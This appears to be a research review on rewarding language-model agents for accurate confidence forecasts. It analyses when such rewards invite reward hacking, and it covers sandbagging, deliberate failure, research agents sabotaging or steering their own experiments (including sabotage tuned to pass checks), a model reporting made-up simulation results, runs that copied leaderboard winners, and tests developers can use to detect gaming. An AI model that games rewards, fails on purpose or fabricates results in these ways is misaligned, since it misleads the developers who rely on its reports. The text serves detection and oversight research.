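Hacking did not always appear where the theory allows it. On BigMath, accuracy with k = 2 was 0.953, 0.752 and 0.319 on easy, medium and hard questions, almost the same as when only right answers were rewarded. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy was 0.651 with k = 2 and 0.657 when only right answers were rewarded. A log score with a weight of about 0.19 did no visible harm on any dataset. With that weight, giving up earns more reward only at confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202.

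The BigMath result is surprising because the model got fewer than a third of the hard questions right and should have gained by giving up on many of them. It may not have known which ones, since after training with k = 2 its confidence on hard questions averaged about 46%, but it was right only 32% of the time. On DeepMath, by contrast, the model gave up even on some easy questions that were probably well within its ability. It may have learned to give up early in training, before it was good enough to earn more reward by trying, but Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to later work. So far, the theory has been more useful for identifying risky rewards than for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose.

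### Losing accuracy under a safe reward

A safe reward doesn't guarantee that a model will keep trying. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used RLCR to train agents that search for documents before answering. They tested three models on three datasets, and in eight of the nine cases accuracy was lower than under a standard reward for right answers. The table gives results for their 3-billion-parameter model on two of the datasets.

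| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calibration error | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Brier, k = 1 (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Brier, k = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

Xuan and colleagues interpret the loss of accuracy as reward hacking. They point out that with k = 1, an answer given at zero confidence receives a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong. This matters for a model that only ever states 0 or 1, unlike the honest model in the proof, which raises its confidence when its chances improve. If the 0-or-1 model has probability p of being right, stating 1 gives it an average reward of 2p − 1, so it does better to state 0 when p is below one half. The reward then gives it no incentive to answer correctly.

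The 3-billion-parameter model seems to have almost always stated a confidence of 0 or 1. Its calibration error and mean squared error agree to three decimal places on all three datasets, as they would if it used only those two values. With k = 1/3, a right answer at zero confidence still gets a reward of 2/3, so even a model that states only 0 or 1 has a reason to answer correctly.

Overconfidence can also make giving up attractive. Under RLCR, a model's expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is its chance of being right and q is its stated confidence, so the reward is negative if q is more than twice p. Before reinforcement learning on BigMath, Tan and colleagues' model was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, which would have given it an average reward of −0.43. Giving up would have raised that to 0, and answering with an honest confidence of 25% would have raised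 it only slightly further, to about 0.06. Training nevertheless led the model to the better of these two options, and its accuracy rose to 67%.

The margin-separated reward ensures that the least confident right answer earns more than any wrong one. A right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] and a wrong one earns −β₂q². If β₁ and β₂ have the same value, β, this is the same as

(1 + β)y − β(q − y)²

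Dividing by 1 + β gives the familiar reward with k = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its honest confidence. On the two datasets in the table, both of Xuan and colleagues' remedies restored the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but its calibration error was at least three times as high as with k = 1. Part of RLCR's calibration advantage probably came from the questions the model gave up on, since those are the easiest to forecast.

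The evidence that k = 1 causes deliberate failure is weaker than the evidence that k = 2 does. Accuracy barely changed with k = 1 in either Damani and colleagues' or Tan and colleagues' experiments, and a drop in accuracy could also come from unstable training. But a weak incentive to try may be a problem in itself. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe gives an honest model only 0.09 for a question it has a 0.4 chance of getting right. On easy DeepMath questions, accuracy was 0.331 with this reward, compared with 0.531 when the reward depended only on correctness.

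### Asking people about their own performance

Economists face the same difficulty when they pay people for a task and then pay them again for accurately judging how well they did. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question but is sure one option is wrong. If the payment for an accurate judgement is large enough, this person may earn the most by choosing that option and reporting that it is almost certainly wrong.

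They find a similar flaw in a well-known 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund. People did arithmetic in groups of four and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. In one part, only the best performer in each group was paid for the arithmetic. Anyone with little hope of winning could therefore do badly on purpose, guess last place and collect the bonus.

Pęski and Stewart study which questions a researcher can pay people to answer honestly without changing how they approach a task. The researcher can always ask what payoff they expect from the task. For a single multiple-choice question with a prize for the right answer, this means asking for the probability of being right. For a test with many questions and a payment for each right answer, the researcher can ask for the expected score, but no payment scheme can get people to report their chance of passing a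 given mark honestly without affecting how they answer the test questions.

To reward honest answers, they use a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a standard tool in experimental economics. In the simplest case, a person states a probability q of being right, and a computer draws a number r at random between 0 and 1. If r is above q, the person wins a prize with probability r. Otherwise the person wins the prize if the answer is right. For someone whose answer is right with probability p, the chance of winning is

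(1 − q²)/2 + qp = ½ + ½[p² − (q − p)²]

The expression in square brackets is the expected reward under RLCR, so the economists' mechanism and the training method give the same incentives for honesty and effort.

### From answers to experiments

The training experiments all used questions with known answers. Applying their results to an agent that forecasts its own experiments is an inference, and experiments differ from quiz questions in several important ways.

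Most importantly, a successful result is not the same as a right answer. A grader marks a deliberately wrong answer as wrong, but if the recipe agent sabotages a run, the developer gets false evidence that the change doesn't work and may abandon a good idea. Adding a reward for success, as RLCR does, would remove the incentive for sabotage but strengthen the incentive to steer results upwards. In the earlier example, where the agent raises a useless change's chance of showing a gain from 0.4 to 0.9, its expected reward improves by 0.15 under the Brier score but by 0.65 under RLCR, from 0.16 to 0.81.

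The developer could instead reward the agent for running a sound test, whatever the result, by giving it a bonus if the test passes checks set in advance. These could require that the old recipe reaches its usual accuracy and that both runs finish without errors. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is never below −0.25, so a bonus of more than 0.25 makes any sound test more rewarding than sabotage that fails the checks. For the log score, the bonus has to exceed 0.693 nats. The agent could still sabotage a run in a way that passes the checks, for example by choosing a learning rate that is only slightly wrong for the new recipe.

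Tan and colleagues leave experiments that partly succeed to future work. Let x be the degree of success, between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent forecasts that x will be q and receives a reward of x − (q − x)². If it honestly forecasts the average of x, its expected reward is that average minus the variance of x. This is never negative, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose, but it has a reason to prefer modest, predictable results. A change certain to achieve 0.4 earns 0.4, while one with an even chance of achieving 0 or 1 earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, although its average result is better.

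Pęski and Stewart's advice to ask about the expected payoff suggests a remedy. If the reward is 2qx − q², the agent does best by stating the average it expects, and its expected reward is the square of that average. The expected rewards for the two changes are then 0.16 and 0.25, so the agent prefers the one with the better average. When x can only be 0 or 1, this reward is identical to RLCR. It still rewards good results, so it has all the problems that come with doing that.

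A research agent may also choose its own task. The proofs compare answers to the same question, so they don't show which question an agent would pick. Under the Brier score alone, the recipe agent can test a change it knows is hopeless and honestly forecast failure, without sabotage. RLCR amounts to the Brier score plus the success bonus described earlier, so under it the agent would pick a change that is almost certain to work.

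Running an experiment properly takes more effort than answering a question. Suppose the developer deducts 0.05 from the agent's reward for the computing time a sound test uses, and nothing for sabotage. If the agent earns a reward only for success, a sound test has a higher expected reward than sabotage whenever its chance of success is above 0.05. Under RLCR, the chance has to be above 0.22, since 0.22² is about 0.05. Ambitious experiments usually have a low chance of success, so the agent would have the most reason to fail these on purpose.

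## Telling gaming apart from honest error

Suppose the recipe agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success for each of twenty changes, and only eight of them help. The agent may know less than it thinks. Training may have pushed its forecasts towards certainty as a side effect. The developer may have kept only the proposals with the highest forecasts, which are often overestimates. Or the agent may have learned that it gets more reward by overstating its chances, for example because engineers work harder on changes it rates highly. The forecasts and results look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know how agents err when they have nothing to gain, and tests that use more than the forecasting record.

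### How agents forecast when accuracy earns nothing

In *The Little Scientist*, agents predicted a range for their scores but gained nothing from accurate or optimistic predictions. They all used the same model, GLM-4.7, to write algorithms that find recurring patterns in DNA, and they differed only in their instructions. Depending on the instructions, scores landed inside the predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time. The lowest rate came from agents that weren't told to compare their last prediction with its result. In four of the five versions, most misses fell below the range, but in the fifth, which made agents fill in a fixed worksheet, misses fell about equally on both sides. Instructions alone may therefore change how often an agent errs and in which direction. A developer who changes the reward and the instructions together can't tell which of them altered the agent's calibration.

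*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found that models' forecasts about their own experiments did not all err in the same direction. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and stated the probability of passing it. Other agents then ran the experiments, and about 37% passed. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers. Four of the models overstated their chances of passing, and the two Claude models understated theirs.

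An agent rewarded for accuracy could set thresholds it is sure to pass, but a high pass rate doesn't prove that it did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the measured value to clear it, and 52% of their sound experiments passed. None of these models was rewarded for accuracy. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea. Three passed with a threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference, and the fourth failed with a threshold of 8 points. Reviewers read all four results as support for the idea.

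Forecasts of effect size can look too cautious when they are not. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 288 proposed changes would alter the score of a small machine-learning system, and analysed 269 of the changes. The best model predicted the right direction 82% of the time and the worst 69%. Bansal and colleagues plotted each model's predictions against the actual changes and fitted a line to them. Every line had a slope below 1, and they concluded that all the models underestimate large changes.

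But an honest forecaster with incomplete knowledge also produces a flat line when its predictions are plotted against the actual changes. If it knows nothing about which changes work, it should predict the average change every time, and the slope is zero. In general, if each prediction is the average result given what the forecaster knows, the slope equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains. To see whether the predictions are too small, a developer has to fit the actual changes against the predictions instead. The slope of that line is R² divided by the slope of the first line.

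| Model | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column, calculated from Bansal and colleagues' figures, is below 1 for every model, which means that on average the models predicted larger changes than actually occurred. A developer who looked only at the flat slopes might suspect the models of holding back.

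The same study found no sign that models overrate their own ideas. They were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own proposals than other models were (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). Ordinary self-preference would therefore be a poor explanation if an agent began to favour its own proposals after training on a new reward.

### Errors in updating beliefs

A reward for surprise depends on the distance between two beliefs, and a model can get that distance wrong even without an incentive to do so. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using a made-up world of proteins. They gave models the prior probabilities of eight protein classes and the exact rules linking classes to measurements, so that a program could compute the correct posterior.

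Models that had to answer immediately did badly. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. When the same models could reason first, their posteriors were almost exact. A harder version required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported made-up simulation results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

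The model invented results even though nothing rewarded it for a larger change in belief. In an agent rewarded for surprise, the same results would look like cheating. A developer should therefore give an agent the tools a problem needs before drawing conclusions from its errors. Filbry and colleagues tested fairly old models, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

A model's stated probabilities can also be less consistent when the developer asks for them in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 90% and one of at least 95%, and checked whether the answers could all be true together. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers conflicted in more than half of the 30 cases for almost every combination of model and consistency rule. Within a single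 conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers conflicted in 10% of cases, and those of Gemma 4, a smaller model, conflicted in one case out of 30. A system that collects the prior and the posterior in separate conversations may therefore record a change of belief that comes only from this inconsistency.

### Errors from training and selection

Training can make a forecaster overconfident even when the reward is a proper score. Suppose a group of attempts all forecast the same experiment, with forecasts that vary slightly around an average of q. Take an attempt whose forecast is higher than the average by a small amount d. Under the Brier score, it beats the group's average by about 2(1 − q)d if the experiment succeeds and falls short of it by about 2qd if the experiment fails. If the true probability of success is p, its average advantage is

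p × 2(1 − q)d − (1 − p) × 2qd = 2(p − q)d

Training therefore raises the forecast when q is below p and lowers it when q is above p, as it should. But some versions of this training also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, to keep the size of the updates steady. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of s, the scores have one of about 2(1 − q)s after a success and 2qs after a failure. The average advantage becomes

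p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s

Because the current forecast, q, has dropped out, training keeps pushing the forecast up whenever success is more likely than failure, until the agent claims to be certain. The same happens with the log score. A developer can prevent this by leaving out the division.

If an agent states a probability of 1 that a change will help when the true probability is 0.6, its expected reward under the negative Brier score is −0.40. It would get −0.24 by stating 0.6. Gaming raises the reward, so an error that consistently lowers it points to a flaw in training or to ignorance.

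Selecting which attempts to count can make honest predictions look wrong. In *The Little Scientist*, a single fresh attempt scored 0.764 on average in the tests that guided the search, and the best of fifteen attempts had an expected score of 0.846. If an agent honestly predicted 0.764 each time and the developer looked only at the best attempt, the prediction would seem too low by about 0.08. Keeping only the attempts with the most optimistic predictions would make the agent's predictions seem too high. Counting every attempt, including the discarded ones, removes both errors.

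Selection also explains the paper's warning that scoring predictions would create a second proxy to optimise. The tests that guided the search were themselves a proxy for performance on real genomic data. In one run, as the agent kept improving its test score, performance on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Selecting among independent attempts, without many rounds of optimisation, can have the same effect. In one of two large pools of such attempts, the algorithm with the best test score did badly on the real data.

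### Agents rewarded for accurate forecasts

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent could have made a forecast of failure come true by failing, so its record is a useful comparison for research agents.

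Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with four variants of a Brier reward lowered the calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the mean squared error from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Always stating a confidence of 5.7% would give a mean squared error of 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. As Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. The agents also got better at identifying which attempts would succeed, since the success rate among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

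If an agent were failing deliberately here, its success rate would fall, and it would become very good at telling its failing attempts from its successful ones at the same task, because it would be deciding which ones fail. After training, Hathidara's agents succeeded in 19% to 20% of attempts, compared with 20% before, and got no measurably better at distinguishing attempts at the same task. In a second simulation, the agent did get better at distinguishing them early in each attempt, but its success rate also rose, from 15% to 26%.

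That fits the theory, because the agents also earned a reward for success. For an attempt with outcome y and stated confidence c, one of the four variants comes to

y − (c − y)² + 0.4c(1 − c)

apart from constants. The first two terms are the RLCR reward, under which failing on purpose doesn't pay. Hathidara added the last term to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1, but it also makes honesty suboptimal. An agent with a chance of success p earns the most by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 0.14 for an attempt that is certain to fail. The two variants that reward forecasts near the middle of the scale ended with calibration errors of 0.115 and 0.114. In the other two, which reward forecasts for differing from the group's average instead, the errors were 0.054 and 0.053. Each variant had only one training run, but the difference is what the formula would lead one to expect. A developer who forgot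 about the extra term could easily mistake its effect for overconfidence.

In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents predict events they cannot control. The system generates about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500, such as whether the high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given date. In the evening, the agent searches the web and states a probability for each question. The system looks up the answers the next evening and only then computes the rewards. Han and colleagues report that accuracy, probability scores and calibration all improved over successive rounds for three open models.

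Questions about events a research agent can't affect, such as the weather in Dallas, are a useful control because the agent can't improve its forecasts by changing the outcome. If training makes the agent overconfident about both the weather and its own experiments, the likely cause is a flaw in training. If its forecasts improve far more on experiments it runs than on events it can't affect, the developer should check how it runs those experiments.

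None of these studies shows a research agent gaming a reward for information or for forecasts on its own experiments, and none was designed in a way that could. The agents that proposed research experiments were not rewarded for accurate forecasts, Hathidara's agents did household tasks, and Han and colleagues' agents forecast public events. Other experiments show parts of the behaviour, such as language models learning to answer wrongly on purpose when doing so increases a confidence reward. *The Little Scientist* also reports a real case of cheating on scores, in which a data leak let two runs read the study's leaderboard and submit identical copies of an earlier winning algorithm. After an audit caught this, all 36 runs from that period were discarded.

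### The pattern each kind of error leaves

The table sets out what the incentives described so far would produce. The rows on gaming are predictions.

| Cause | Expected pattern | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The agent's errors resemble those of an outsider who reads the same plans | The errors remain when another agent runs the experiments |
| Flaw in training | The same distortion appears on every topic, including events the agent can't affect | Correcting the training removes it |
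| Selection | The attempts the developer kept differ from the discarded ones | Counting every attempt removes it |
| False priors | Results the agent should have expected keep surprising it | Its forecasts improve when it is rewarded for accuracy |
| Exaggerated posteriors | Beliefs move too far, in whichever direction pays | It makes the same errors where a program can compute the exact posterior |
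| Sandbagged forecasts | Calibration is good, but very different experiments get similar forecasts | Its choices separate successes from failures better than its forecasts do |
| Uncertain but worthless experiments | Forecasts are honest and close to 0.5 | Only a judgement about whether the questions matter |
| Steering results | Forecasts are much better than an outsider's | The advantage disappears when another agent runs the experiments |
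| Failing on purpose | Confident forecasts of failure come true | The experiments succeed when another agent runs them |

### An independent forecaster and a separate run

Suppose the recipe agent predicts a 0.9 chance that a change will show a gain, while an independent forecaster who has read the plan predicts 0.4. The agent may have useful knowledge, be overconfident, or intend to steer the result. The table shows the expected squared errors (lower is better) when the agent runs the experiment itself and when another agent does.

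| Why the agent states 0.9 | Agent's error, own run | Independent forecaster's error, own run | Agent's error, separate run | Independent forecaster's error, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the chance is 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| It is overconfident, and the chance is 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| It steers the chance from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

An agent that knows what the results will be and one that steers the results toward its predictions get identical figures on their own runs. On separate runs, the agent that steers looks overconfident. The developer needs both comparisons to tell knowledge, steering and overconfidence apart.

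Kanke made the first comparison with agents that had no reward for accuracy and didn't run their own experiments. The independent forecaster was a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the source paper and the experimental plans. The agent's mean squared error was 0.006 lower than the forecaster's, with a 95% interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher, so there was no clear difference. In the example above, steering opens a gap of 0.25 per experiment, so an agent that steered one experiment in ten would gain an average of 0.025, which a study of this size could probably detect.

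The choice of independent forecaster affects the result. A copy of the agent from before training is a better choice than a copy of the trained agent, which would share any flaw from its training. A panel is harder to beat. In *rTaste*, the average forecast of six models had a mean squared error of 0.179, lower than the agents' 0.192, so an honest agent can lose to a panel without withholding anything.

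For the separate run, another agent has to write its own code from the plan. Kanke also had the original code rerun on a new machine, and the verdict on the threshold stayed the same in 403 of 407 cases. Rerunning the code catches invented results, but it repeats any flaw in the code, such as giving the old recipe too little training. Reviewing the code can help find these flaws. When Kanke had defects planted in ten experiments, a majority of three AI auditors caught eight of them and raised no false alarms on the ten originals.

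Different agents usually get similar results from the same plan. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and in 58 cases the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The larger differences had innocent causes. Some plans left choices open, such as which extra data to use, and some implementations failed, for example because a model set its own time limit and stopped before training had finished. One such failure in the recipe agent's work would be weak evidence of gaming. But innocent mistakes should move results away from the agent's forecasts about as often as towards them, so a developer should look for a long series of differences that all favour the forecast.

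Having another agent carry out the same plan can't expose an agent that fails through its choice of plan, because a faithful run will produce the same failure. Bansal and colleagues asked models for some ideas that would improve the score and others that would worsen it, all of which had to be ideas a competent researcher might propose in good faith. Claude Fable 5.1's ideas improved the score 88% of the time when the model was trying to improve it and 15% of the time when the model was trying to worsen it. For Kimi K3 the figures were 52% and 27%. A capable agent can therefore deliberately choose plans that look reasonable but will probably fail.

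### Reversing the reward

Changing what the agent is rewarded for can expose gaming, because an honest forecast shouldn't depend on the reward. The developer can ask for forecasts of the same experiments twice, telling the agent first that it will be rewarded for accuracy and then that it will be rewarded for surprise. If it gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, it knows more than it admits when rewarded for surprise, since an agent that was merely ignorant would have no reason to change its answer.

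An agent that gives the same answer under both descriptions of the reward may still be gaming it. Training may have made it state low priors regardless of what it is told about the reward, or it may recognise that it is being tested. A stronger test is to train two copies from the same starting point, one with each reward, and compare them on experiments that neither has seen.

The developer can test for steering in the same way, by rewarding one copy when changes help and the other when they don't, and having both test the same 100 changes. If each finds gains in about half of them, the difference has a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. Shares of 70% and 30% would show that at least one copy is influencing its results, but a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. A copy could also produce failures by choosing changes that are unlikely to work. To catch this, the developer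 would let each copy propose its own changes and compare how often they work. Training two copies is expensive, and the result applies to the copies, which may have learned tricks that the original agent never used.

### Comparing forecasts with choices

An agent that withholds knowledge from its forecasts may still use it when it makes decisions. Suppose the recipe agent forecasts 0.5 for each of 100 changes, then chooses 20 for a full-scale run and is rewarded for each one that helps. If 18 of the 20 help, the agent almost certainly knew more than it forecast. At least 18 would help only about once in 5,000 times if each change had an independent 0.5 chance of helping.

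This test works only if the choice matters to the agent and the agent's goal is clear. The agents in *rTaste* ranked their five experiments by how worthwhile they seemed, knowing that all five would run. The top-ranked experiment passed its threshold in 47% of cases and the bottom-ranked one in 29%. These agents earned nothing for being right, though the gap could look like a preference for safe predictions. Their rankings largely followed the order in which they had written the experiments, and they tended to write the obvious ones first. Before attributing a research agent's preference for predictable experiments to its reward, a developer should measure how strongly the same model prefers them without a reward.
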